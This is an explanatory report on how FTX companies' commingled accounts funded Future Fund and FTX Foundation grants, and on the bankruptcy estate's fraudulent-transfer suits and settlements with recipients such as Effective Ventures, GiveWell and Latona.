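# Where the money for FTX Future Fund grants came from, and why the FTX bankruptcy estate sought it back

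## The companies, the charity and the shared bank accounts

The FTX Future Fund was a grant programme of the cryptocurrency group FTX. It opened to the public in February 2022 and funded projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Many grants went to work on AI safety and to organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how money and careers can do the most good. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, owing its customers billions of dollars. The bankrupt companies' new managers examined the bank records and concluded that the grant money had come from accounts that mixed customers' deposits with the companies' own cash. They then tried to recover some of it.

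Tracing that money requires knowing which company was which, because the organisation that announced a grant could be different from the one that wired the funds.

### The companies and their owners

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, gave up control at about 4:30 a.m. on 11 November 2022. His successor was John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist who had worked on the collapse of Enron. Ray's first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filings. Six days later, in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) sorted the companies, all of which Bankman-Fried had controlled, into four groups.

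FTX.com was the main exchange, a website where people outside the United States deposited money and traded cryptocurrency. FTX Trading Ltd, the company behind it, was registered in Antigua and started business in May 2019. Bankman-Fried held a controlling stake through Paper Bird Inc, a Delaware company that he owned outright. Ray put the stake at about 75%, with some 600 outside investors holding the rest. FTX Trading's *Complaint* (2023), from the lawsuit that the bankrupt companies brought against Bankman-Fried's parents ten months later, gives about 80%. The later figure is probably better, because Ray had been in the job for less than a week and described his charts as preliminary.

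FTX US was a separate exchange for American customers, founded in January 2020. Its parent was West Realm Shires Inc, in which Bankman-Fried held 52.99% and his co-founders Gary Wang and Nishad Singh held 16.93% and 7.83%.

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay started Alameda Research as a trading firm in November 2017, before either exchange existed. By the end, Bankman-Fried owned 90% of it and Wang owned 10%, so any trading profits belonged to the two of them. Ray found that FTX.com had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of the system that automatically closes a trader's losing positions, and that someone had used software to conceal the misuse of customers' funds.

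North Dimension Inc was a shell company belonging to Alameda. The crypto news site DL News reported that it was founded in August 2020 and that its website presented it as a leading online shop for consumer electronics. In December 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Bankman-Fried had customers send money to North Dimension to hide that Alameda controlled the account. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, alleged that Alameda chose the name so that nobody would connect the company with it.

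FTX Trading, Alameda, North Dimension, Paper Bird and the FTX US companies all went into bankruptcy. Ray, their new chief executive, had trouble establishing how much cash they had. He said the group had no central control of its cash and no accurate list of its bank accounts or of the people who could sign for them. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging applications that deleted messages after a short time, and he encouraged employees to do the same. Any explanation of why a particular company paid a particular grant therefore has to rely on the records that survived.

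### The Foundation and the Future Fund

The FTX Foundation was a Delaware non-profit, legally separate from the trading companies. It changed its name to FTX Philanthropy in 2022. The bankrupt companies' complaint dates the change to July in one paragraph and to "late 2022" in another.

The Foundation did not file for bankruptcy. In his first tally of the group's cash, Ray listed FTX Philanthropy Inc among the companies outside the proceedings, with $10,877,387 in the bank. The Foundation was still outside the bankruptcy in May 2024, when five of the bankrupt companies, including North Dimension, sued it and three other defendants, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

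Outsiders had trouble establishing the Foundation's legal status even while it was giving money away. Someone writing for the University of California, Irvine, commented under the Future Fund's launch post that the university had been unable to confirm the Foundation's 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities. Someone at Berkeley asked for the Foundation's full name and its charitable status in the Bahamas. Joseph Bankman, Bankman-Fried's father and a tax professor at Stanford, was senior adviser to the Foundation but was employed by FTX US. In January 2022 he wrote that the group had considered making his son's money available through an outside philanthropy consultancy, "our own 501(c)(3)", a foreign charity or Alameda itself.

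The Future Fund was part of the Foundation. In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) described itself as a philanthropic fund making "grants and investments to ambitious projects". It planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its interests included safe artificial intelligence, preventing catastrophic pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the launch team also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill. The first open call closed on 21 March and drew about 1,700 applications. The Fund did not account for all of the Foundation's giving. Beckstead (2022) noted in *Future Fund June 2022 update* that the update left out a range of other Foundation activities.

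The launch post listed Bankman-Fried as the Foundation's main funder and Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, another senior figure in the group, as major contributors. Because all four were individuals, an applicant would have had no reason to think the donor was FTX Trading or Alameda.

In his emails, however, Bankman treated the charity's account and the companies' accounts as interchangeable when paying for charitable projects. In 2022 he told the Foundation's chief executive that he would decide on certain requests himself and that "We'd fund them from FTX or Alameda". That July he asked an FTX US administrator to send $50,000 from the Foundation and added that, if this was difficult, "we can just send it from FTX.us". Both emails come from FTX Trading's complaint, whose lawyers chose them to make a case against him, and neither is about a Future Fund grant.

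The two descriptions can both be true in a formal sense. Alameda's books recorded loans of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Singh, and a founder who borrows from his company and gives the money away is, in a sense, a donor. A bank record identifies the account that sent the money, but it doesn't establish whether the company was making its own gift or advancing money to an owner who then gave it. The group's bookkeeping is little help in settling that question.

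The Fund ended on the night before the bankruptcy, when its team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for them. They expected the Fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Avital Balwit, who had joined after the launch, also signed. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dated the resignation to Thursday (10 November). The letter's forum timestamp is 02:04 on 11 November, but this is apparently in universal time, which makes it the evening of the 10th in America.

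The $10.9 million that Ray found in the Foundation's account explains the team's pessimism. The team had talked of giving away at least $100 million in a year, but the programme had no endowment close to that size. It needed new transfers from the group, and those had stopped.

### Four accounts that fed the Foundation

Commingling is the mixing of money that belongs to, or is owed to, different people in a single account. An exchange that keeps customers' deposits in separate accounts can count them at any time and return them. Once an exchange mixes the deposits with its trading profits, loans and rent money, a bank statement shows only the combined total.

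On 26 June 2023 the bankrupt companies published their second interim report, on "the commingling and misuse of customer deposits at FTX.com" (PYMNTS, *FTX Recovers $7 Billion as Unnamed Lawyer Enters Debtors’ Crosshairs*). In an accompanying statement, Ray said that the commingling dated from the exchange's first days and that former executives had directed it (The Block, *FTX.com exchange owed customers $8.7 billion, debtors say*).

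According to the writers Castor and Gerard, who summarised the report, customers' dollars went into Alameda's bank accounts from the start. When banks began to reject wires to those accounts, the group started using North Dimension, whose name did not suggest a crypto business.

Ray's investigators estimated that FTX.com owed its customers $8.7 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. Unchained (2023) reported that more than $6.4 billion of that was ordinary currency and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar) that the group had misappropriated. The old management's accounts showed none of this. The balance sheet of the FTX.com companies for 30 September 2022 listed total liabilities of $466 million, which excluded customer deposits. Alameda's balance sheet for the same day listed $310 million of custodial funds due to customers but no custodial funds among its assets. Ray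 said he had no confidence in either document.

The investigators wrote that transfers from various accounts had funded the Foundation's grants, and they identified four of these accounts by holder and a four-digit number. All four held a mix of customer and company money. Customers paid directly into two of them, which the report calls primary deposit accounts.

| Account | Holder | Did customers pay in directly? |
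|---|---|---|
| North Dimension-8738 | Alameda's shell company | Yes |
| Alameda-4456 | The trading firm | Yes |
| Alameda-4464 | The trading firm | Not named as a primary deposit account |
| FTX Trading-9018 | The company behind FTX.com | Not named as a primary deposit account |

For a grant paid in dollars, then, the money travelled roughly like this:

1. A customer of FTX.com wired dollars to the bank account that FTX had given for deposits. The account belonged to Alameda or, later, to North Dimension. FTX credited the same sum to the customer's balance on the exchange, so the customer saw the money as still there.
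2. In the bank, the dollars joined whatever company money the account already held. Staff could then move funds on to other accounts in the group, which is presumably how customers' money reached Alameda-4464 and FTX Trading-9018.
3. Staff transferred money from one of these accounts to the Foundation.
4. The Foundation paid the grantee.

The Foundation also regularly had a group company wire the grant directly to the recipient, which combined steps 3 and 4 into a single payment that bypassed the charity's own bank account.

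The investigators established that the four accounts contained customer money and that the Foundation drew on them, but they conceded that they could rarely match an asset to one source. Huang and Pettigrove (2023) explain in their summary of the report that the group had mixed its operating money with customers' deposits so thoroughly that tracing mostly fails, even when forensic accountants attempt it. Suppose that an account holds $60 million from customers and $40 million from trading, and that $1 million leaves it for a charity. The bank statement does not show which source the $1 million came from. A claim that a given grant "was customer money" therefore goes further than the report does. Ray's early view was that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known of the shortfall or of any commingling of digital assets.

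### Debtors, the estate and fraudulent transfers

A company that files under chapter 11 of the United States Bankruptcy Code becomes a debtor and keeps operating under court supervision while it works out how to pay its creditors. The filing also creates an estate, which consists of the debtor's property and its legal claims against others. Ray's team, and later the FTX Recovery Trust, managed FTX's estate on behalf of its creditors, who were mainly FTX's customers.

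A bankruptcy estate can seek to undo certain payments, called fraudulent transfers, that the debtor made before it filed for bankruptcy. A transfer is intentionally fraudulent if the debtor made it to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It is constructively fraudulent if the debtor was insolvent, or became so by paying, and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. The second form requires no bad intent, and neither form requires the recipient to have done anything dishonest.

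The second form exists because a gift from a company that can't pay its debts reduces what its creditors receive, however good the cause. A company that owes $100 and has $60 can pay its creditors 60 cents on the dollar. If it first gives away $10, it can pay them only 50 cents.

Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, an estate can challenge transfers made in the two years before the filing. It can also use state fraudulent-transfer law, which usually covers four years. In the suit against Bankman-Fried's parents, FTX Trading and its fellow plaintiffs relied on Delaware and California law. The bankruptcy filings were made in November 2022, so the federal period starts in November 2020 and the four-year period in November 2018, six months before FTX.com opened. The Future Fund launched less than nine months before the filings, so every grant it made after its launch falls within both periods.

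## Grants paid directly by FTX companies

Ray's investigators gave two examples of grants that reached the recipient without passing through the Foundation's bank account. On 19 May 2022, the Foundation authorised $300,000 for someone to write a book about "how to figure out what humans' utility function is (are)". A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome based on how much a person values it. On 30 June, it funded a $400,000 grant to an organisation that posted animated YouTube videos about effective altruism and the related rationalist movement. The investigators did not name the organisation, but the description fits the channel Rational Animations.

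Both wires came from North Dimension-8738, the shell company's account that FTX.com customers paid into directly. The investigators attributed both grants to the Foundation, so it is unclear whether the Future Fund chose them, although both projects look like ones it would have supported.

The two payments reduced North Dimension's balance by $700,000 and left the Foundation's balance unchanged, regardless of who chose them. The recipients thought they were dealing with a charity, but their bank statements presumably showed a wire from an unfamiliar company. The account mixed customer money with other funds, so the wires do not show how much of the $700,000 came from customers.

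### The gifts to Stanford

The estate's lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, gives a much fuller picture of how people in the group picked a company to pay for a gift. Both parents taught law at Stanford. In the complaint of 18 September 2023, FTX Trading and four other debtors alleged that Bankman had directed more than $5.5 million of the group's money to the university. They described five payments:

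| Date | Amount | Payer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2021 | $500,000 | Paper Bird, with money from FTX Trading | Donation to the university |
| A few months after February 2022 | Bitcoin that sold for $4,010,579 | Alameda | Pandemic preparedness |
| Soon after a proposal in March 2022 | $500,000 | Alameda | First part of a $1.5 million gift proposed as the Foundation's |
| After a request in July 2022 | $10,000 | FTX US | Sponsorship of a blockchain conference |
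| Weeks before the bankruptcy | $500,000 | FTX US | Donation to the law school |

The five payments total $5,520,579. According to the complaint, the whole sum was paid between November 2021 and May 2022, but the total exceeds $5.5 million only if it includes the two later payments from FTX US.

The estate did not identify these FTX-linked gifts as Future Fund grants. The pandemic gift did fall within one of the Fund's areas of interest, and a member of the Foundation's staff saw the proposal. The conference sponsorship had no obvious connection with the Fund's aims.

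The Paper Bird gift took an indirect route, apparently for tax reasons. On 9 November 2021 Bankman asked the general counsel of Alameda and FTX Trading whether Paper Bird, his son's holding company, had $500,000 to give. The lawyer thought it did, because it had raised $303 million in the latest investment round. Four days later an employee pointed out that Paper Bird had no bank account and suggested paying from another company. Bankman replied, "We want Paperbird to do this because it can use the deduction." A charitable deduction reduces the taxable income of the company that makes the gift.

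Paper Bird's new account opened on 26 November with a balance of zero. FTX Trading made deposits of $1 million and $500,000, and Paper Bird wired $500,000 to Stanford the same day. Paper Bird was formally the donor, but the money came from FTX Trading.

Alameda used Bitcoin for the largest gift. In February 2022, Bankman sent a project officer at the Foundation a proposal to give $4 million to a Stanford professor and the medical school for a pandemic preparedness fund. He called it "pretty much of a no-brainer". The officer had worked for Alameda and had once been Bankman-Fried's roommate. A few months later, Alameda transferred the Bitcoin from its account on FTX.com.

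The estate alleges that Bankman-Fried had the exchange's software changed in about July 2019 so that Alameda could keep withdrawing after its balance fell below zero. If Alameda's account was overdrawn when it made the Bitcoin gift, Alameda was in effect giving away other customers' coins.

The $500,000 wire from Alameda most resembles the two North Dimension grants. Bankman had proposed a $1.5 million gift from the Foundation and suggested that they "get someone from the Foundation to sign it and then fund it". He told an employee to wire the first $500,000, which came from Alameda's bank account. For the conference sponsorship, Bankman considered whether the Foundation or FTX US should be the donor and wrote that $10,000 was "so little it doesn't really matter".

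Stanford has confirmed part of this account. *Sam Bankman-Fried's father wanted to keep $5.5 million donated to Stanford* (Weiss, 2023) reports a university spokesperson's statement that Stanford had received gifts from the Foundation and FTX-related companies, largely for pandemic prevention and research, and would return them in full. The spokesperson did not say in the statement who had directed the gifts.

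### How insiders financed their giving

The group's executives also made gifts in their own names with money from Alameda. One method was to treat the money as a loan. The estate's best-documented example is a $10 million gift from Bankman-Fried to his parents, which it alleges happened as follows:

1. In January 2022 Bankman emailed his son, the group's lawyer Daniel Friedberg and others with several ways to make the gift without immediate tax. The easiest, he wrote, was to "add 10M to the 250M loan Sam has from Alameda", after which his son would give the money away.
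2. Friedberg agreed that they should document the payment as a loan to Bankman-Fried, followed by a gift.
3. On 24 January Bankman-Fried proposed sending the money to his father's account on the FTX US exchange. Bankman replied, "perfect!"
4. Bankman-Fried moved $10 million from Alameda's account on FTX US to his own. About 20 seconds later the same amount moved from his account to his father's.
5. By the end of the month Bankman had made six withdrawals totalling $6,775,000, all of which went to bank accounts he held jointly with Fried.

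The loan gave the tax advantage, because borrowed money has to be paid back and so is not income. Bankman expected his son to owe tax only when he repaid the loan or Alameda cancelled it. He said this could happen in a year when his son "donates a lot", so that charitable deductions would offset some or all of the tax.

If the loan was genuine, Alameda exchanged $10 million in cash for a $10 million claim on Bankman-Fried, and he was the donor. The estate argued that the loan was only a label, and that Alameda gave the money to his parents and received nothing. It found no sign that Bankman-Fried meant to repay, and the transfer did not appear in the activity logs of the group's accounting software. The missing entry is weaker evidence than it would be at an ordinary company, because the estate itself said the group often failed to record loans properly. The 20-second gap shows that the money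 only passed through Bankman-Fried's account, which would be expected whether or not the loan was genuine.

The estate alleged a wider pattern of this kind. In an earlier suit against Friedberg, FTX (2023) alleged that he had helped insiders move billions of dollars out of the group through "so-called lending", investments and donations. The complaint against the parents includes a September 2022 email about Ryan Salame, who ran the group's Bahamian subsidiary. Bankman wrote that Alameda had given Salame a lot of money, which Salame had used for political donations, and that the two of them had "talked about categorizing these as loans". They appear to have discussed what to call the payments after Salame had spent the money.

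The evidence on political giving is stronger, because some of it comes from guilty pleas. Singh admitted in court that in 2022 he had made political donations in his own name, partly with money transferred from Alameda, and that he had not chosen the recipients. He also said he knew that Alameda's money "had to be coming, effectively, from FTX customer funds". The estate matched several of Alameda's transfers to donations. On 15 July 2022, for example, Alameda sent Singh $2 million, and he gave $1 million to the Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising committee, the same day.

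Paige Owens, an FBI accountant, traced similar payments for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023. She found seven wires totalling $47 million from Alameda to Bankman-Fried's personal account between January and April 2022, according to Blockworks' *‘This is a joke,’ Judge Kaplan scolds lawyers*. Prosecutors said much of this then went to Democratic committees and to two organisations that his brother Gabriel ran, Guarding Against Pandemics and Building a Stronger Future. The estate had already alleged that most of the $35 million Bankman-Fried directed to Guarding Against Pandemics came from Alameda accounts, according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried using company funds for criminal defense, FTX says*.

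Owens had not examined how the money got into Alameda's accounts. The defence suggested that it could have been trading revenue. Owens's evidence supports the claim that Alameda paid for the gifts, but does not establish that the money came from customers.

In the Foundation grants that the investigators described, the money went from a company's account to the Foundation or directly to the grantee, without passing through an insider's account. Neither the complaint against the parents nor the reported trial evidence traces a Future Fund grant through a loan to an insider. Such loans may have played a part, though, because the Fund's launch post named four individuals as donors, and the group's staff could have treated company transfers to the Foundation as those people's personal contributions.

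### The parents' reply and the end of their case

The estate challenged the $10 million gift as a fraudulent transfer. For the Stanford gifts, it instead alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of people who run a company to act in its interests. Bankman was not a director, so the estate argued that he had acted as one in practice. As a fallback, it alleged that his son had breached this duty and that Bankman had helped him.

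On 15 January 2024, Bankman and Fried asked the court to dismiss the case. Their lawyers argued that neither parent had ever held an executive role and that being the founder's parents was "not actionable", according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's parents seek to dismiss FTX lawsuit against them* (2024). They called the allegation about Stanford "of no legal significance" because the estate had not alleged that either parent received any of the donated money. They also argued that the complaint did not allege any intent to make a fraudulent transfer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried Parents Move to Dismiss FTX’s Bankruptcy Suit* (2024).

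The parents' lawyers had earlier told Weiss that the claims were "completely false". A spokesperson added that most of the Stanford money had gone to vaccine research and that none of it had benefited the couple. The pandemic gift made up about 73% of the total, which is at least consistent with the claim about vaccine research. The estate argued that the family did benefit, because it was getting credit for the companies' money. It quoted a Stanford employee who had described the donations as "all of the giving from the Bankman-Frieds".

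The argument about Bankman's role seems the more important of the two. Someone who runs a company can breach their duty to it by giving away its money, even if they keep none of it, but someone who only gives advice may not owe the company that duty. The emails about Stanford suggest that staff generally did what Bankman asked, but the parents never had to respond to this evidence at a trial.

The debtors filed an amended complaint with additional facts in March 2024. The two sides then agreed to a series of postponements, and the court approved the fifth on 28 June, according to PacerMonitor's *Alameda Research LLC et al v. Bankman et al* (2023). The estate later dropped the case. Protos' *FTX dropped lawsuit against Allan Bankman and Barbara Fried* dates the dismissal filing to February, which must mean February 2025. Protos called the outcome a settlement but gave no terms. The dismissal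 was "without prejudice", so the estate kept the right to sue again, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Customer money and charity at the criminal trial

The most direct evidence that customers' money went to charity came from Peter Easton, a University of Notre Dame accounting professor whom the Department of Justice hired to trace billions of dollars through FTX and Alameda. At trial on 18 October 2023, a prosecutor asked whether FTX had ever spent its users' deposits, and Easton answered, "Oh, yes", according to CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’* (2023). He told the jury that the uses included charitable donations, investments, property and politics.

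Easton worked from bank statements, crypto wallets and the exchange's databases. DL News' *Alameda, FTX spending spree ‘must have come from customer funds’* reports that prosecutors asked him about one category of spending after another, including charitable donations, and that in almost every case he said most of the money had come from customers. He also testified that $1.1 billion of customer deposits went to Alameda between 4 January and 11 February 2022. Blockworks reported that much of it was spent on political donations, property, venture investments and charity. The $10 million gift to the parents was made during that period, which ended before the Future Fund opened to the public.

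The size of the shortfall supports his conclusion. By June 2022, FTX owed customers about $11.3 billion in ordinary currency, and FTX and Alameda had roughly $2.3 billion to pay them. Blockworks' *FTX customer money bought SBF’s parents a $16.4M house in the Bahamas* lists Easton's totals for customer money spent by that month, including $228 million on property and $195.2 million paid to insiders, but gives no equivalent total for charity.

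Defence lawyer David Lisner suggested that the results depended on the dates prosecutors had chosen. Easton replied that he had tried longer and shorter periods and reached the same conclusions about which assets paid for the spending.

The investigators believed they could rarely match an asset to one source. Easton could be more confident, mostly because his conclusions concerned larger sums. In the earlier example, an account holds $60 million from customers and $40 million from trading. If $50 million leaves it, at least $10 million must have come from customers, because the trading money could cover only $40 million. If $300,000 leaves it for a book, the trading money could have covered that many times over. Easton's method can therefore show that customers paid for much of the group's spending, including its charity as a category, without showing that they paid for a particular grant.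 He also identified some Alameda bank accounts that held no customer funds, so a payment from Alameda did not necessarily come from a mixed account.

The jury that convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud did not have to decide which money paid for any individual grant. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, and Bankman-Fried has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

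## Grants that passed through other charities and people

Many FTX grants changed hands more than once. A company would fund the Foundation, the Foundation would pay a charity, and the charity would pass some of the money on. Bankruptcy law gives people different defences depending on their place in such a chain, so the route affected whom the estate could pursue and how strong its case was.

### Who has to repay

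Once a court has undone a payment, section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code (*Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*) lets the estate recover the money from the initial recipient, from anyone for whose benefit the debtor made the payment, and from any later recipient. The estate cannot recover from a later recipient who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that a court could undo the payment. Nor can it recover from anyone who then receives the money from that person in good faith, even if they gave nothing for it.

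An initial transferee can't use this defence and has to rely on section 548(c). Jones Day's *Imputation of Agent's Knowledge to Transferee in Bankruptcy Avoidance Litigation* (2024) explains that this section protects a recipient who acted in good faith and gave value. The protection covers only the value the recipient gave the debtor. A supplier that honestly sold the debtor $70,000 of goods for $100,000 could keep $70,000.

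Suppose FTX Trading gives the Foundation $100,000, which the Foundation grants to a charity. The charity pays a researcher $60,000 in salary and gives $40,000 to a smaller charity.

- The first charity gave nothing for the grant, so it may have to repay all $100,000.
- The researcher worked for the $60,000 and can keep it.
- The smaller charity received a gift, so the estate could pursue it for $40,000.
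- If the researcher donates $5,000 of the salary to a food bank, the food bank can keep it.

The estate can collect the $100,000 only once, however many of these people it sues.

A party that merely handles the money, such as a bank processing a wire, is a conduit and usually doesn't count as the initial transferee. Courts generally ask whether the party could use the money for its own purposes. They have disagreed about whether later recipients must also have had control. Fox Rothschild's *Conflicting Opinions on Whether Immediate or Mediate Transferees Must Exercise Control* (2020) describes a Tenth Circuit ruling that only later recipients who had control are liable. It also describes another court that refused to follow that ruling and warned of "perverse incentives", because someone could knowingly take a debtor's property and owe nothing. The FTX cases are in Delaware, where the Tenth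 Circuit's rulings are not binding.

These rules give the following starting positions for an FTX grant:

| Route | Likely initial transferee | What the grantee would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| FTX company to grantee | The grantee | Good faith, and value given to the company |
| FTX company to Foundation to grantee | The Foundation | Value, good faith and no knowledge that the payment was voidable |
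| FTX company to Foundation to charity to re-grantee | The Foundation | The same, for both the charity and the re-grantee |

The estate sued Goodly Labs, a non-profit that received $685,000 in two payments in 2022, and argued that the money moved from the bankrupt companies through the Foundation to Goodly in a single transaction. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let that argument go forward in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 27 February 2026. She relied partly on the allegation that each sum left the companies and reached Goodly on the same day. If the estate proves there was a single transaction, it could then argue that Goodly was the initial transferee and has no defence under section 550(b), a question Owens did not have to decide.

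Whether a charity received an ordinary gift directly from FTX or through an intermediary matters less than it seems, because both defences require the recipient to have given value, and the recipient of a gift gives none. The route matters more to people who did paid work for an intermediary. They gave value to the intermediary but usually none to FTX, and section 550(b), unlike section 548(c), does not specify that the debtor must have received the value.

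### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures consisted of two linked charities, one American and one British, that housed many of effective altruism's main organisations. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. When Effective Ventures announced its settlements with the estate, it said the payments totalled $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and the Foundation in 2022.

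| Charity | Year received | Amount received | Amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charity | 2018 and 2019 | About $2.7 million | Nothing |
| US charity | 2022 | $22.54 million | $22.54 million |
| UK charity | 2022 | $4,246,503 | $4,246,503 |

The American charity therefore returned about 89% of the FTX money at issue in its settlement. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, November 2023) reported that FTX Trading had asked the court to approve the deal. Several people discussed the motion (docket entry 3745) in a thread Habryka started on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought the charity most likely had no workable defence for the 2022 money and had won a concession on the earlier transfers. The 2018 transfers were probably too old to challenge, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent then, while the 2019 transfers were tiny.

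According to the same thread, the estate's lawyers also wrote in the motion that they were not pursuing the re-grantees because suing many small recipients would cost too much to be worthwhile and some of them might have additional defences. The commenter took these defences to mean the one for later recipients in section 550(b), but wondered whether the lawyers believed this or were offering a standard reason for approving a settlement.

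I find the cost argument more persuasive than the legal one.

Re-grantees who had received plain gifts would have struggled to show that they gave value in return. But the American charity repaid in full what it had received in 2022, so the estate had nothing further to collect from the re-grantees for that year.

Effective Ventures did not pass all of its FTX money on to other organizations. Commenters who read the settlement papers wrote that the American charity's FTX money was mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can had about $750,000 each. The Centre and Giving What We Can were then projects inside Effective Ventures, not separate legal entities, so Effective Ventures was the final recipient of their shares.

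Effective Ventures probably received the money in good faith. Mintz, the law firm it hired to investigate its relationship with FTX, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. But good faith does not make up for not giving value in exchange for the money.

Effective Ventures said the settlement money either had come from FTX originally or was being used with the original donor's support. Habryka guessed that the funder Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but Effective Ventures did not name a donor. A representative said new donations would not go towards the settlement.

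The British charity confirmed its share to Civil Society (*Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*, 2024). The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened an inquiry into the charity after FTX collapsed. The Commission took no part in the settlement talks, and noted that the charity had decided to settle after taking independent legal advice. According to Effective Ventures, the Commission concluded that the trustees had complied with their legal duties and acted "diligently and quickly".

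### GiveWell and the New Venture Fund

GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, received FTX money through at least one intermediary. The New Venture Fund, another American charity, used money from FTX to make a $1.5 million grant to GiveWell. In May 2022 GiveWell directed the money to its Top Charities, the programmes it recommends most strongly.

The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half of the grant, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and returned $625,000 in May 2024:

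- Half of $1.5 million is $750,000.
- The difference between $750,000 and $625,000 is $125,000, which is the implied allowance for costs.
- GiveWell's payment was about 42% of the original grant.

If the New Venture Fund received the same allowance, the estate recovered $1.25 million in total, or about 83% of the grant. Effective Ventures returned all of its 2022 money.

The two charities had conflicting interests over whether the New Venture Fund was only a conduit. If it had merely passed on money that FTX had earmarked for GiveWell, it could have argued that it was a conduit and owed nothing. If that argument had succeeded, GiveWell would have become the initial transferee and lost the defence available to later recipients. An equal split spared both charities from litigating this, although GiveWell did not give that as its reason for agreeing.

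GiveWell said that the settlement protected its Top Charities from claims over their grants. Without that protection, the estate might have sought the unrecovered part of the $1.5 million from those charities. GiveWell had already passed on the FTX money, so it paid the settlement from its unrestricted funds, which donors allow it to spend as it chooses.

### Latona and the life-science companies

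In July 2023 Alameda and FTX Trading sued to recover about $71 million that had gone to life-science companies. Many of the deals were in the name of Latona Biosciences Group, which was set up in the Bahamas in May 2022 and presented itself as a non-profit belonging to the FTX Foundation. The estate called it a "sham non-profit company", according to Throuvalas in *Crypto Exchange FTX and Alameda Seek to Retrieve $71 Million*.

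OffshoreAlert's *Alameda Research* lists the defendants as six companies, along with Latona, the Foundation, Bankman-Fried, the Future Fund's chief executive Nick Beckstead, and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who ran Latona. The largest recipient was Platform Life Sciences, a Canadian company. *Jason's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the disputed money into a $3.25 million gift to Platform and $68.3 million of investments, advance royalties and other payments. Most of the $68.3 million also went to Platform.

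Latona's $50 million payment to Platform did not pass through Latona, because Latona had no bank account yet. Rheingans-Yoo asked the head of operations at FTX Ventures, the group's investment arm, to wire the money on Latona's behalf. Of this, $35 million was for an agreement giving the investor a right to future shares. The other $15 million was a cash advance on a purchase, for which Rheingans-Yoo had "an email, no formal agreement". The estate alleged that nobody tried to document the advance properly until September.

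If the wire went out as he requested, Latona never held the $50 million and Platform was the initial transferee. Platform would then have to show that it gave value to Alameda, even though the investment was in Latona's name. If Latona had received the money first, Platform could have argued that the rights it gave Latona counted as sufficient value.

The estate also alleged that Latona did little or no due diligence and often paid far more than the investments were worth. It quoted Beckstead calling the deals "ill-advised and not well-evaluated". It further alleged that the Foundation agreed to the $3.25 million gift without knowing whether Platform was a non-profit. Jason thought these allegations were mainly meant to stop the companies from arguing that they had given fair value.

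The estate also alleged that the payments "actually were made for the benefit of Bankman-Fried", who hoped to gain political influence. Section 550 allows recovery from the person a transfer was meant to benefit, so this could make him liable for money he never received. Jason considered this allegation weak because companies often give to charity for public relations, and it was unclear how profits flowing to a non-profit would have enriched Bankman-Fried.

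The claim against Beckstead concerned only the $3.25 million gift. The estate accused him and Rheingans-Yoo of helping Bankman-Fried breach his duties to FTX, but did not allege that either knew of the fraud against customers. Rheingans-Yoo denied the claims and said he had analysed each investment carefully, according to jk in *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*.

Platform's Canadian company asked the court to dismiss it from the case, arguing that it had too little connection with the United States. In *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences Inc*, Judge Dorsey (2023) refused on 20 December 2023 and allowed the estate to gather more evidence about the company's US connections. He found the testimony of Platform's chief executive "not credible" but did not rule on whether the payments were fraudulent transfers. The suit was still open in early 2026, according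 to jk's article, a repost from a crypto news site.

### Rheingans-Yoo's bonus

Rheingans-Yoo was also a creditor of FTX. Bankman-Fried had recruited him in April 2022 to work on the group's charitable giving. His terms, recorded in a shared Google document, included a discretionary bonus of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as a donation to a charity of his choice. In September, Bankman-Fried told him that his bonus for the first half of the year would be $650,000 in cash and $650,000 in grants he could direct. According to jk, Rheingans-Yoo had received $375,000 of the cash and had not yet chosen a charity when FTX collapsed.

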